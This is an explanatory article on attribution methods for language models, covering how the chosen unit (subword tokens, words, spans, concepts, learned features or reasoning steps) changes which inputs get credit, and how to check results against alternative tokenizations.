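# How the choice of explanatory unit shapes conclusions about model reasoning

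## What an explanatory unit is

A language model is a neural network that learns patterns from a large body of text. It can continue a passage, answer a question or sort documents into classes. It turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and returns an output, but no one has written down the rule that connects the input to the output. People who build or audit these models often want to know why a model produced a particular output. A common form of explanation is *attribution*, which assigns each piece of the input, or each part of the network, a number for its share of the credit for one output.

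*Explanatory units* are the pieces that an explanation divides a text or a network into. In text they may be sentences, phrases, words or the smaller fragments that the model itself processes. Inside the network they may be single neurons or patterns of activity across many neurons. The *granularity* of an explanation is how large its units are. The units have to be chosen before any scores can be calculated, though this often happens by default. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, point out that many attribution methods use the units of the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text for the model, and that these can be too small.

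### One review, explained five ways

Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It labels this invented review "negative": "The photography is lovely and both leads are a pleasure to watch. 3 out of 10." The label depends mainly on the score.

Real classifiers come close to this. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, trained one on IMDB film reviews, and it labelled 95.9% of test reviews correctly. They then searched automatically for small edits that would flip its label. One review praised the acting, the characters and the comic moments and ended with "7/10". Changing only that rating to "4/10" turned the prediction from positive to negative. Across 902 reviews that flipped after very small edits, ratings were among the tokens that the search removed and inserted far more often than their frequency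 would predict. These reviews were selected from 5,000 because a small edit was enough to flip them, so their number doesn't measure how often the classifier behaves this way.

An explanation of the invented review could take several forms.

- In *tokens* (the pieces of text the model processes), it is a long row of numbers, with high ones on "3" and on "10" or its digits, and low ones on "lovely" and "pleasure".
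- In *words*, "10" gets one number however the model cuts it up.
- With a *span* as the unit, meaning a run of consecutive words, the phrase "3 out of 10" gets a single number and takes nearly all the credit.
- A *concept* is a property that a person can name and that different wordings can express. Here it would be "states a score", which also covers "three stars out of ten".
- A *learned feature* is a direction in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network. A second model finds it, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. Someone might look at the texts where this feature is strong and label it "low numerical rating".

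All five explanations can be right about the same prediction, but they suggest different next steps. A developer who sees high scores on two digits might look for a problem with numerals. If the explanation is the phrase, they might remove ratings from the training data. If it is the concept, they might test whether "three stars" has the same effect, which a list of the tokens in this one review couldn't show.

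The rating is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) call shortcuts artifacts and define them as properties of the text that correlate with the label in the training data but would not in an ideal sample of the real task. They distinguish granular artifacts, such as single tokens, from abstract ones, such as the amount of word overlap between two sentences. Ratings are granular, and token scores usually find them. In 78% of the test reviews, all of which contained a rating, a number from 1 to 10 was among the five tokens that scored highest under Integrated Gradients (explained below).

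### How a tokenizer cuts up text

Before a language model can process a text, its tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model then looks up a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, for each token. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025) explains that frequency mostly determines what enters the vocabulary. Common words are single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several pieces, called subwords.

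Tokens are usually built by byte-pair encoding (BPE). Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, the documentation of a widely used software library, gives an example in which the training text contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12, "bun" 4 and "hugs" 5. BPE starts from single letters and joins the adjacent pair that occurs most often. Here "u" and "g" are adjacent 20 times, so "ug" becomes a token. "Un", with 16, comes next, and merging continues until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. WordPiece, the procedure behind the BERT family of models, instead merges pairs that occur together more often than the counts of their parts would predict. With the same five words, its first merge is "gs", which joins the last letter of "hug" to the plural ending.

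Neither merging rule uses any information about meaning, so the pieces need not match words or even sensible parts of words. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, give a sentence in which "grandpa" becomes "grand" and "pa", and "Himalayas" becomes "Himal" and "ayas". An attribution method will return a score for "ayas" that is hard to interpret. Most tokenizers also break up multiword names, because they split text at spaces before any merging starts. Altıntaş and colleagues note that "New York" therefore cannot be one token, however common it is. *LiteToken* (2026) mentions newer tokenizers that lift this restriction and learn "superwords" spanning several words.

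Models differ most in how they tokenize numbers, which matters for the film review. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that Llama 3 encodes "10" as one token, while Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 use two. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) attributes this to general rules for numbers. Qwen and early Llama models give each digit its own token, while newer Llama models have a single token for every number of up to three digits. "3 out of 10" therefore contains one more token that could receive credit in some models than in others, regardless of the attribution method.

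### How methods assign credit

An *attribution score* is a number saying how much a unit contributed to a chosen output. The output has to be a number as well, such as the probability of "negative". The most direct way to get a score is *ablation*: remove or replace a unit, run the model again and record the change. If $F(x)$ is the output for the original text and $F(x^{(s)})$ the output with unit $s$ replaced, the score is

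$$\xi_s = F(x) - F(x^{(s)}).$$

Removing a piece of text always means putting something in its place, even if only a gap. A method measures contributions against a *reference input*, which represents "nothing present". This may be a row of mask tokens, an embedding of all zeros or an average over other texts.

Ablation miscounts credit when units affect the score jointly. Suppose, for simplicity, that the classifier's "negative" score is 1 if the text contains both "3" and "10", and 0 otherwise. Removing either number from a text that contains both lowers the score from 1 to 0, so ablation gives each a credit of 1. The credits add up to 2, although the score was only 1. The two numbers have an *interaction*, an effect that appears only when several units are present together.

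The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, avoids the double counting. For a set $N$ of $d$ units, let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the units in $S$ are present, less its output on the reference input. Then unit $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

A unit's Shapley value is the average change it makes when the units are added one at a time in random order. Adding "3" makes a difference only if "10" is already there, which happens in half of all orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½.

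*Integrated Gradients* adds up the output's gradient (its rate of change with respect to the input) along a straight path from the reference input $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

With both methods, the scores sum to the difference between the outputs on the real input and the reference input. In a language model, the path usually runs through the token embeddings, so the method produces scores for tokens. An analyst who wants scores for words or phrases has to combine the token scores afterwards.

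None of this guarantees *faithfulness*, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, rather than what people find convincing. The usual test, as Amara and colleagues describe it, gives the model only the parts that scored highly and checks whether the original prediction comes back. They also note that a text with holes in it may be unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. The choice of unit affects how serious this problem is, since deleting a whole sentence usually leaves readable prose, whereas deleting "10" from "3 out of 10" leaves "3 out of".

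### What the choice of unit settles

Choosing a unit settles what can receive credit, what counts as absent, and how to divide the credit for joint effects.

Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that an attribution has no fixed meaning until someone has listed the "eligible features", the things to which an explanation may assign a score. A list of tokens has no entry for "states a score", so no token-level method can return that answer. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) makes the stronger argument that many unrelated concepts fall on the same token, so crediting the token doesn't show which concept was at work. In a film review, "3" might be a rating, the number of sequels or the length in hours. This is a fair objection to inferring a concept from a single score, but it has less force against the simpler claim that this "3", in this sentence,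 affected the output.

Different units have to be removed in different ways, so what counts as absent depends on the unit. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) lists the manner of removal as one of three choices behind removal-based methods, along with which model behaviour to measure and how to summarise the results. An analyst can replace a token with a mask or delete a whole phrase. Removing the concept "states a score" requires rewriting the review so that it states none in any wording, while removing a learned feature means setting its activation to zero and leaving the text alone. The results can differ a good deal. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested a BERT-based classifier on 100 reviews with ratings. Deleting the rating flipped 9% of predictions, inverting it so that 1 became 9 flipped 34%, and setting it to 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones flipped 38%. Presumably the rest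 of the text usually supports the same label, so the classifier can often predict it without the rating. Testing only deletion would have made the classifier's reliance on the rating look minor.

When an output depends on several units jointly, the choice of unit can change the attribution scores even though the function from text to output stays the same. The classifier in the earlier example needs both "3" and "10", so each word has a Shapley value of ½. If the tokenizer splits "10" into "1" and "0", all three tokens are necessary and each gets ⅓, which gives "10" a total of ⅔ against ⅓ for "3". If the unit is the whole phrase "3 out of 10", the phrase gets 1.

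The reference input can also change the shares. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1), which has the same structure as the film example. Integrated Gradients gives each input ½ when the reference is (0, 0), but gives everything to $x_2$ when the reference is (1, 0), because $x_1$ never changes along that path. They treat both answers as valid relative to their reference. Some methods report the joint effect separately instead of splitting it; *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes explanations that score single tokens from those that score pairs of tokens or pairs of spans.

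The size of the units also determines how much computation an explanation takes. Computing exact Shapley values for $d$ units requires the model's output on all $2^d$ subsets, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 units. An IMDB review has about 230 tokens, which is far over that limit, but splitting it into a dozen sentences gives 4,096 subsets, which is feasible.

Explanations can also disagree because they use different attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. So if two explanations differ in both unit and method, we can't tell whether the unit caused the disagreement. Which unit works better can also depend on the method. *Tokengeist* (2026) reports a small test on 20 conversations that traced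 which earlier passages a model's later turns drew on. Sentence units generally worked better for a method that averages attention weights, which tend to concentrate on punctuation, while word units worked better for AttnTrace.

### Input, network and written reasoning

Tokens, words, phrases and sentences are units of the input that a reader can point to on the page. A concept is also a unit of the input when someone defines it by what the text says, though a model may represent concepts internally too.

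Units inside the network are harder to point to. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) define a unit as any smaller part of a network that can have its own meaning, and allow it to be any function that turns an input into a single number. This includes neurons, directions in activation space and SAE features. They distinguish the unit from the text description someone attaches to it. This distinction matters because a feature can strongly affect the output and still have the wrong label. Neurons are awkward units because networks represent more features than they have neurons, so one neuron takes part in several features. This is the main reason for training SAEs. Researchers also attribute behaviours to circuits, which are small sets of network parts.

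A third family of units, the model's own earlier output, exists only in models that generate text. Suppose a generative model, asked about the same review, first writes "The reviewer gives a low score" and then "negative". The first sentence becomes input to everything after it, so it can receive credit. Nguyen used Integrated Gradients to measure how much credit such text receives in short answers to 120 general-knowledge questions. When the model's own earlier tokens were eligible, they received 29% of the total, compared with 25% for the question. The answers were at most 16 tokens long and contained no extended reasoning, so the share could be quite different in a long chain of steps.

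| Unit | In the film review | Where it comes from | Who defines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword token | "3"; "1" and "0" | Merge rules learned from text counts | The tokenizer's developer |
| Word | "10" | Spaces and punctuation | Writing conventions |
| Phrase or sentence | "3 out of 10" | A parser, or marking by hand | The analyst |
| Concept | "states a score" | A list of named properties | The analyst |
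| Neuron | One number in one layer | The network's architecture | The model's developer; training gives it a role |
| Learned feature | A direction that is strong on low ratings | A second model trained on activations | The training procedure; a label comes later |
| Reasoning step | "The reviewer gives a low score" | The model's own output | The analyst, who decides where to cut |

The last column matters when an explanation is inadequate. An analyst's concept may correspond to nothing the model uses, and a learned feature may have no good name. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model designed with both possibilities in mind. The model's score for each output token is exactly the sum of contributions from known concepts, contributions from unknown concepts, and a residual. Adding these up over a passage gives a ranking of concepts and a measure of how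 much of the output the ranking leaves unexplained.

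## State the question before choosing the unit

A classifier returns one label for each review, so it is clear which output an explanation is about. A generative model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token it writes joins the text from which it computes the next. If the prompt is $q$ and the answer consists of the tokens $a_1,\dots,a_T$, the probability of the answer is

$$P(a_1\mid q)\cdot P(a_2\mid q,a_1)\cdots P(a_T\mid q,a_1,\dots,a_{T-1}).$$

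Every token in a model's answer except the last is the output of one prediction and an input to later ones. The question "What explains this output?" could therefore be about one token or the whole answer, and the explanation could cite the prompt alone or also the tokens the model has already generated.

### The five parts of an Attribution Contract

Nguyen asks an analyst to state five choices, including which features are eligible, and calls the full set of choices an Attribution Contract.

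- The *score* is the number that the attribution divides up. It might be a token's probability, its log-probability or its logit, the raw value from which the model calculates probabilities.
- *What the analyst holds fixed* stays in the model's input at its real value but can't receive credit.
- The *target output* may be one token, a phrase or the whole answer.
- The *generation process* is how the model arrives at its text. Most models write from left to right. A masked-diffusion model starts from blanks and fills them in over several rounds, so an analyst could also ask which round settled on "Paris" as the capital of France.
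- The *eligible features* are whatever may receive credit. Choosing tokens as the unit settles only part of this, because the analyst still has to decide whether tokens of the prompt, of the answer or of both are eligible.

In Nguyen's example, a model is told to translate "The dog is black." into French and writes "Le chien est noir." The process is the same in all three settings below, and the score is a log-probability.

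| Setting | Target | Held fixed | Eligible | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | "noir" | Nothing | Prompt and "Le chien est" | What helped the model predict this word at this point? |
| Prompt-conditioned | "noir" | "Le chien est" | Prompt | Given the French so far, what in the prompt led to this word? |
| Span-level | The whole French sentence | The French sentence | Prompt | What in the prompt made this translation likely? |

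Integrated Gradients gives most of the credit to "Le chien est" in the local setting, since those words narrow down what can come next, and to "black" in the prompt-conditioned setting. Both results are correct, but someone checking whether the model translated the adjective from the source needs the prompt-conditioned one and could easily be misled by the local one. The span-level score adds up the log-probabilities of all the French tokens, each given the ones before it, so "dog" can receive credit for "chien" as well as "black" for "noir".

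### What changed in the experiment

Nguyen measured the size of the effect on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, with the 120 general-knowledge questions mentioned earlier. In the local setting, 29% of the attribution went to the model's own earlier tokens and 25% to the question. The system prompt, which holds standing instructions, received 10%. The remaining 36% went to template tokens, the markers that separate the parts of a conversation. Much of that went to the marker that opens the text, which tends to receive attribution in many models even though it carries no content.

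Nguyen then held the earlier answer tokens fixed and attributed only to the prompt. This removed the 29% and also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.63, where 1 would mean the same order, and on average only about half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens stayed in the top five. An analyst therefore can't get the prompt-conditioned answer by computing local scores and deleting the unwanted rows.

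Integrated Gradients also has a problem with OLMoE because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. As the method moves from the reference input to the real one, the router can switch sub-networks, which makes the output jump in a way the gradients don't capture. The scores should add up to the change in output, but on 60 questions the median gap was 56% of that change with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Holding the router's choices fixed reduced the gap to 17% at 200 steps. The rankings were still useful, since deleting tokens in order of their scores beat deleting them in random order for 91% of targets. But the shares of 29% and 25% are sums of imperfect scores, so the four-point difference between them is weak evidence.

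The experiment has other limits, most of which Nguyen states. It used one attribution method and a small part of a set of 3,610 questions. The comparison with a diffusion model doesn't isolate the generation process, because the two models also differ in size, architecture and training data. The contract provides a way to specify a question but no rule for deciding which question an application needs.

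### Credit for the model's own words

Suppose a model summarises a document and includes a fact that isn't in it. A developer computes scores for the invented token, with the document and the summary so far both eligible. Most of the credit lands on the preceding words of the summary, and the developer concludes that the document had nothing to do with the mistake. Nguyen calls this the *self-attribution fallacy*: reading local next-token scores as if they described the influence of the prompt. To find out which part of the document contributed, the developer would have to hold the summary so far fixed and make only the document eligible. The two analyses also suggest different repairs, one to the way the model generates text and the other to a passage in the source. (*Self-attribution* has an unrelated meaning in *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), where it is the model's own statement of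 which information it relied on.)

However, Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that holding earlier output fixed discards influence that passes from the prompt through the generated text. Take the model that reads the film review, writes "The reviewer gives a low score" and then answers "negative". Suppose "3 out of 10" gets all the credit for that sentence, while the sentence gets 0.8 of the credit for the answer and the wording of the question directly gets the other 0.2. The rating then gets no credit for the answer if the analyst holds the sentence fixed, but gets 0.8 if the analyst passes the sentence's credit back to its sources.

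Walker and Ewetz do this for every generated token. They set negative scores to zero, scale each token's incoming scores to sum to 1, and collect them in a matrix $A$. The total influence along all paths is then

$$Y=A(I-A)^{-1}=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots,$$

where each further power adds paths with one more intermediate step. They tested this on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with arithmetic problems into which they had inserted irrelevant sentences. Tracing spread credit more evenly over the relevant sentences in 17 of 20 comparisons with the usual approach. That measure assumes that the model relied on all the relevant sentences about equally, which might be false. A deletion test doesn't need the assumption, and tracing won there in every comparison. The method does assume that influence passes along in fixed proportions, and it ignores any text that made a later token less likely.

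Nguyen treats the traced scores as belonging to a different contract, which seems right, but that contract is the one that matters for many audits. If auditors want to know whether a rating in the prompt affected the verdict, scores that hold the model's own restatement of the rating fixed will understate the rating's effect.

### Which output to explain

The choice of score matters even with a single target token. Nguyen attributed the logit, log-probability and probability of the same tokens and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt. The rank correlations were between 0.47 and 0.62, so this choice mattered about as much as holding the earlier tokens fixed. The lowest correlation was between probability and log-probability, even though one rises whenever the other does. The gradient of a probability $p$ is $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$, so at any one point the two rank inputs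 identically. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path on which $p$ changes, so it weights the points differently for the two scores. Removing units one at a time gives the same ranking for both, because the removal that lowers the probability most also lowers its logarithm most.

An analyst can also ask why the model chose one token over another. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2 the text "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". The explanation depends on the question, even though the model and the units stay the same. If the question is simply why GPT-2 predicted "barking", the explanation tends to highlight the word just before, since "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing". If the question is why it predicted "barking" and not "crying", the explanation highlights "dog". If the question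 is why it predicted "barking" and not "walking", the explanation highlights "stop".

This works well for mistakes if a suitable alternative exists. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, looked for the first wrong token in failed answers and a replacement that would have put the model back on a correct course. They found usable pairs for 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark. Most of the other failures had no replacement that worked. In 12 cases where they tried different replacements, the results changed only partly, and an average of 7.5 of the ten tokens that contributed most stayed the same.

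Sometimes no single token is a good target. In translation, several phrasings may be about equally likely, so choosing one to explain is arbitrary. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) offers two alternatives, which attribute changes in the whole distribution over next tokens or in the model's confidence.

A probability and a written answer can also give opposite results. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) tests a model that chooses between candidates and names a fact missing from a rejected candidate's profile. Adding that fact to the profile changed the model's written choice, but adding an unrelated sentence of similar length did not. When the model had to answer in one token, the probability of that candidate rose from 0.055 to 0.079 with the relevant fact and to 0.089 with the unrelated sentence. An attribution based only on that probability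 would have ranked the unrelated sentence above the relevant fact.

### Units defined by hand

Captum, an open-source library for explaining models, lets analysts define their own units. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution*, a tutorial on the same example, notes that the tokenizer can split "Palm" into "Pal" and "m". A score for "m" alone would mean little. Replacing the whole word "Palm" isn't much better, because the result is probably not a city in Florida, and the output may change only because the text is strange.

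The analyst can instead write the prompt as a template with slots for name, city, state, occupation and pronoun. Captum empties a slot by default, so removing the name leaves a sentence without a subject. The tutorial therefore supplies "Sarah", "Seattle", "WA", "doctor" and "Her" as replacements. Changing one slot at a time still produces "Seattle, FL" and pairs "Sarah" with "His", so the tutorial groups city with state and name with pronoun. This leaves three units, few enough to compute exact Shapley values.

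Shapley values are useful here because ablation can miss a cause. The tutorial describes a model that predicts someone plays golf if they are a lawyer or live in Palm Coast. When both are true, removing either fact doesn't change the prediction, because the other is enough, so ablation gives both a score of zero. Their Shapley values would be ½ each.

In the 2023 paper, Miglani and colleagues kept the five slots separate and scored the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." "Dave" scored 0.47 for golfing and −0.45 for cooking, and "His" had the same signs with smaller values. "Palm Coast" scored 1.08 for golfing, more than either. Captum computes each token's probability given the target text before it, so the cooking scores measure influence on the choice of "cooking" after "playing golf, hiking, and", not on whether the model would mention cooking at all. If an analyst names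 no target, Captum explains up to 25 tokens of the model's own most likely continuation, according to its *LLM Attribution Classes*.

### Matching the question to units and evidence

The negative score for cooking isn't yet evidence of a gender stereotype, though it looks like one. To test for an unwanted influence such as gender, the analyst should treat everything in the text that conveys the attribute as one unit and change it all together. The tutorial's later version replaces both "Dave" and "His" but uses a mixture of two women's and two men's names with matching pronouns, so it measures the effect of being Dave rather than someone else. A test for gender would compare men's names with women's directly, over many names and prompts, and would check how much the output varies between two men's names. If replacing Dave with John changes the answer as much as replacing him with Sarah, gender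 may not be the reason. Token scores are still a good way to find things to test. Liu and colleagues traced a Llama model's prediction of "liberal" to "Columbia" and of "conservative" to "the South", so one test would be to swap the places and keep the rest of the text the same.

Confirming a suspected data artifact requires evidence about the training data, which no score for a single input can supply. Words or phrases are reasonable first units, since many artifacts are particular wordings. The analyst then has to show that the cue appears with the label in the training data more often than the task justifies, and that editing the cue changes the model's predictions. Sarpong and Commey recommend also testing the attribution method by planting a known shortcut in the data and checking whether the method recovers it. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026)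 describes a tool for generative models that scores input tokens and separately searches the training corpus for similar documents. A similar document shows that the model could have learned the association there, though it may have learned it elsewhere.

When the question is where a claim came from, the natural units are the passages the model was given. A citation isn't enough evidence, because a model that already knows an answer can write it down and then attach a passage that fits, as *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) points out. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tests this directly by replacing the value with a false one in every passage, including the titles, and having the model answer again. The model used the passages if it reports the false value and relied on memory if it reports the original. This test needs a fresh answer, whereas Nguyen's span-level setting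 keeps the original answer and recalculates its probability. The test also doesn't identify which passage the model used. *ContextCite* (2024) does so by removing various combinations of sources, recording how the probability of the statement changes, and fitting a linear model that gives weight to only a few sources. Removing one source at a time would be simpler, but if two passages contain the same fact, removing either may have no effect, as with the lawyer in Palm Coast.

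Questions about mechanism need units inside the network. Tan and colleagues describe a model that had to repeat a request word for word and then give an answer beginning with a double angle bracket. After repeating the request, it instead wrote "First", the opening of a later sentence in the prompt. The input scores showed that the prompt's "First" favoured the error and its brackets counted against it, but not why the model still made the error. Tracing the scores through the layers showed that the bracket moved ahead at layer 16, then "First" gained ground again at layers 18, 20 and 23. Confirming this account would require altering what those later layers contribute and checking that the model then writes the bracket.

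Input scores alone were enough to explain most failures on three of the four benchmarks. On mathematics problems, many failures remained unexplained even after tracing. In one, the model wrote "0" instead of "1" while calculating a power. Tan and colleagues used one unit per token per layer, and they suspect that explaining arithmetic errors requires units as small as single neurons.

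## Check whether tokenization is driving the result

Attribution methods usually score tokens first, and different token boundaries might have ranked a different word highest. An analyst can check this directly, because a tokenizer's vocabulary nearly always allows the same text to be split in more than one way.

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "cat", which a model could receive as one token or as smaller pieces such as "c" and "at". A word of $n$ letters has $n-1$ gaps between letters, each of which may or may not be a token boundary, so it has up to $2^{n-1}$ splits, depending on which pieces are in the vocabulary. The tokenizer always returns the same one, called the *canonical* split. *Retokenization* means giving the model one of the other splits, which changes the tokens but not the text.

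### Running the control

1. Fix the text, the target output and the attribution method. Spaces and invisible characters are part of the text, since they can shift a model's choice by themselves. Leave template tokens in their usual form, because they absorb a good deal of credit and the question isn't about them.
2. Generate other splits. The procedure used by Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, starts from the canonical tokens, selects each one with a set probability, and rebuilds it from shorter tokens, choosing at random among all the valid ways. A low probability changes only a few words.
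3. Run the model on each split and record its output, along with the probability of the original answer.
4. Recompute the attribution scores from scratch for each split.
5. Convert the scores to a unit that exists under every split. Each token usually belongs to a single word, so if $\phi_i(t)$ is the score of token $i$ under split $t$, the score of word $w$ can be $s_w(t)=\sum_{i\in w}\phi_i(t)$.
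6. Compare the word scores across splits, for instance by rank correlation or by counting how often the same words make the top five.

An analyst can also score single characters by dividing each token's score equally among its letters, but the letters may not have mattered equally. Adding token scores to get a word's score is also a choice, and it can give a different result from scoring the word as one unit. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 6.16 and 1.27 for the two tokens of "Catalonia", but 6.38 for the word treated as one unit, below the sum of 7.43. The analyst has to use the same rule for every split.

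Suppose "3" and "10" are the top two words in the film review under 19 of 20 splits, and the prediction stays negative under all 20. The finding then doesn't depend on where the tokenizer cut the text, and the analyst can report it in terms of words rather than tokens. It could still be wrong, because the rating comes at the end of the review, and a method that always credited the end of a text would give an equally stable result.

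If instead the scores change while the output stays the same, the cause is sometimes only arithmetic, as when "10" gained Shapley credit in the earlier example just by becoming two tokens. In that case the analyst shouldn't read anything into small differences between words' scores, and should probably switch to a larger unit.

The explanation may also have changed because the model's behaviour did. A model computes its output from a sequence of tokens, so tokenizing the same text in two ways gives it two different inputs. If the model processes them differently, accurate explanations of the two runs should differ too. A change in the output is a clear sign of different processing, but the model could also reach the same output through a different computation.

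### How much a new split changes the model

Zheng and colleagues gave three instruction-tuned models prompts from 20 English benchmarks, split into tokens at random, and the models kept most of their accuracy. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran a similar test on six tasks in 27 languages. The table shows the share of normal performance each model kept.

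| Study | Model | Random splits | One character per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, English | Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| | OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi, 27 languages | Gemma 3 12B | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| | Qwen3 8B | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 59.0% |

Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies and lost about twice as much in the multilingual one, though the benchmarks and the methods of drawing random splits also differed. Losses were larger in languages whose words the tokenizer normally cuts into more pieces. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages out of the main comparison, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, because Qwen's tokenizer already cuts their words almost into single characters. That leaves few other splits to try, so the control can't show much for Qwen in those languages.

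An unusual token split can also give the model information. When Zheng and colleagues split a question into characters and gave it to base models, which have had no instruction tuning, the replies were full of errors like "I aam glade tio hear". They conclude that models understand the text but process it as if it contained misspellings. A base model continues in the same style, while an instruction-tuned model answers fluently. So if retokenizing a base model's input changes an attribution, the change may reflect the apparent misspellings.

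Some ways of splitting text into tokens improve performance. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do when adding commas, accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. If the digits credited in an explanation of one of these sums differ between the two groupings, that could well reflect a real difference in how the model calculates.

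Jain and colleagues examined both the model's internals and its answers. They found that *segmentation symmetry*, their term for a model treating every split of a text alike, develops during training but stays incomplete. In one test, they told OLMo 2 7B that two texts were identical, gave it a Wikipedia passage with the resplitting applied to every token, and then measured its surprisal (the negative logarithm of each token's probability) on the same passage in canonical tokens. Surprisal averaged about 2.5 nats per token without the first copy and about 0.06 with it, so the model could evidently read the resplit text almost perfectly.

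To see how far the internal computation changed, they took programming prompts and compared the hidden state (the list of numbers the model holds at a given layer) at the last token of each prompt. For layer $\ell$ and split $\mu$, the displacement from the canonical split is

$$\mathbf{x}_\ell^{\mu}=\mathbf{h}_\ell^{\mu}-\mathbf{h}_\ell^{0}.$$

During pretraining, the average displacement shrank in the early and middle layers but didn't disappear, and it grew in the final layer. Prompts with typos showed the same pattern. The final layer differs from the one before it only by a normalization step, so part of the growth there may be due to scale. But the canonical and resplit prompts clearly produce different activations, which matters for anyone who attributes an output to parts of the network.

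Changing the split also changed the answers. Jain and colleagues ran each benchmark question with the canonical split and with 150 others, always taking the model's most probable next token so that only the split could alter the result. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B failed more often with resplit prompts than when it sampled several answers to the canonical prompt, and heavier resplitting made failure more likely, but it solved a few problems only from a resplit prompt. For five problems they tried 256 splits each, and 20 of the 1,280 led to a working program. They then gradually undid those 20 splits by merging one pair of tokens at a time. This gave 459 more working splits for three of the problems, but for the other two, every merge they tried made the program fail.

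If the model generates new code under each split, an attribution will often explain a different program each time. The analyst can avoid this by keeping the original output and measuring its probability under each split, as in Nguyen's span-level setting. Resplitting lightly also makes sense. In Jain and colleagues' tests on HumanEval, resplitting did more damage than typos, though the comparison may be somewhat unfair to resplitting because they put typos only in the written description of each function. Gemma and Pythia models lost much more performance on this benchmark than Qwen3 8B, which lost very little.

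### Phantom edits

Models can also change how a word is split into tokens when they write. Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, put brackets around 5% of the words in news articles, not counting common words such as "the", and told open models to replace only the bracketed words. When they compared the tokens as well as the text, they found that a model sometimes wrote the original word again with different tokens. They call this a *phantom edit*, a replacement that appears only in the tokens.

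A model can change the tokens without changing the text because several token sequences can decode to the same string. One model split "unbelievable", originally a single token, into "un", "bel" and "ievable". Others split "HIV" into "H" and "IV", or "rights" into "right" and "s". Ayoobi and colleagues sort the cases into eight types, several of which involve spaces. For example, many vocabularies have separate tokens for "February" with and without a leading space, and a model may swap them. These two are the same string only if the comparison ignores spacing.

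Models in the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, including larger ones, made phantom edits in a test of more than 11,000 trials. For Gemma 3 4B, 72% of these edits swapped one token for one other token. Ayoobi and colleagues attribute these swaps mainly to tokens that have variants with and without a space. About 20% of the edits used more tokens than the input had, and 2% used fewer. The brackets may have contributed to the spacing cases, since a word directly after a bracket has no space before it. The large majority of Gemma 3 4B's phantom edits therefore probably didn't involve a word breaking into new pieces.

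Ayoobi and colleagues argue that the models "believe" they have made a replacement, and that tokenization hides an ability to reason. The evidence is indirect. When they blocked the tokens involved, phantom edits fell to about 0–5% of trials, and most models also left a smaller share of words unchanged. But blocking tokens that spell the original word makes it harder to copy, so replacements should become more common whatever the model had been doing before. A simpler explanation is that the model failed to find a new word and copied the old one, and that the experiment's random sampling sometimes picked a less common tokenization of it.

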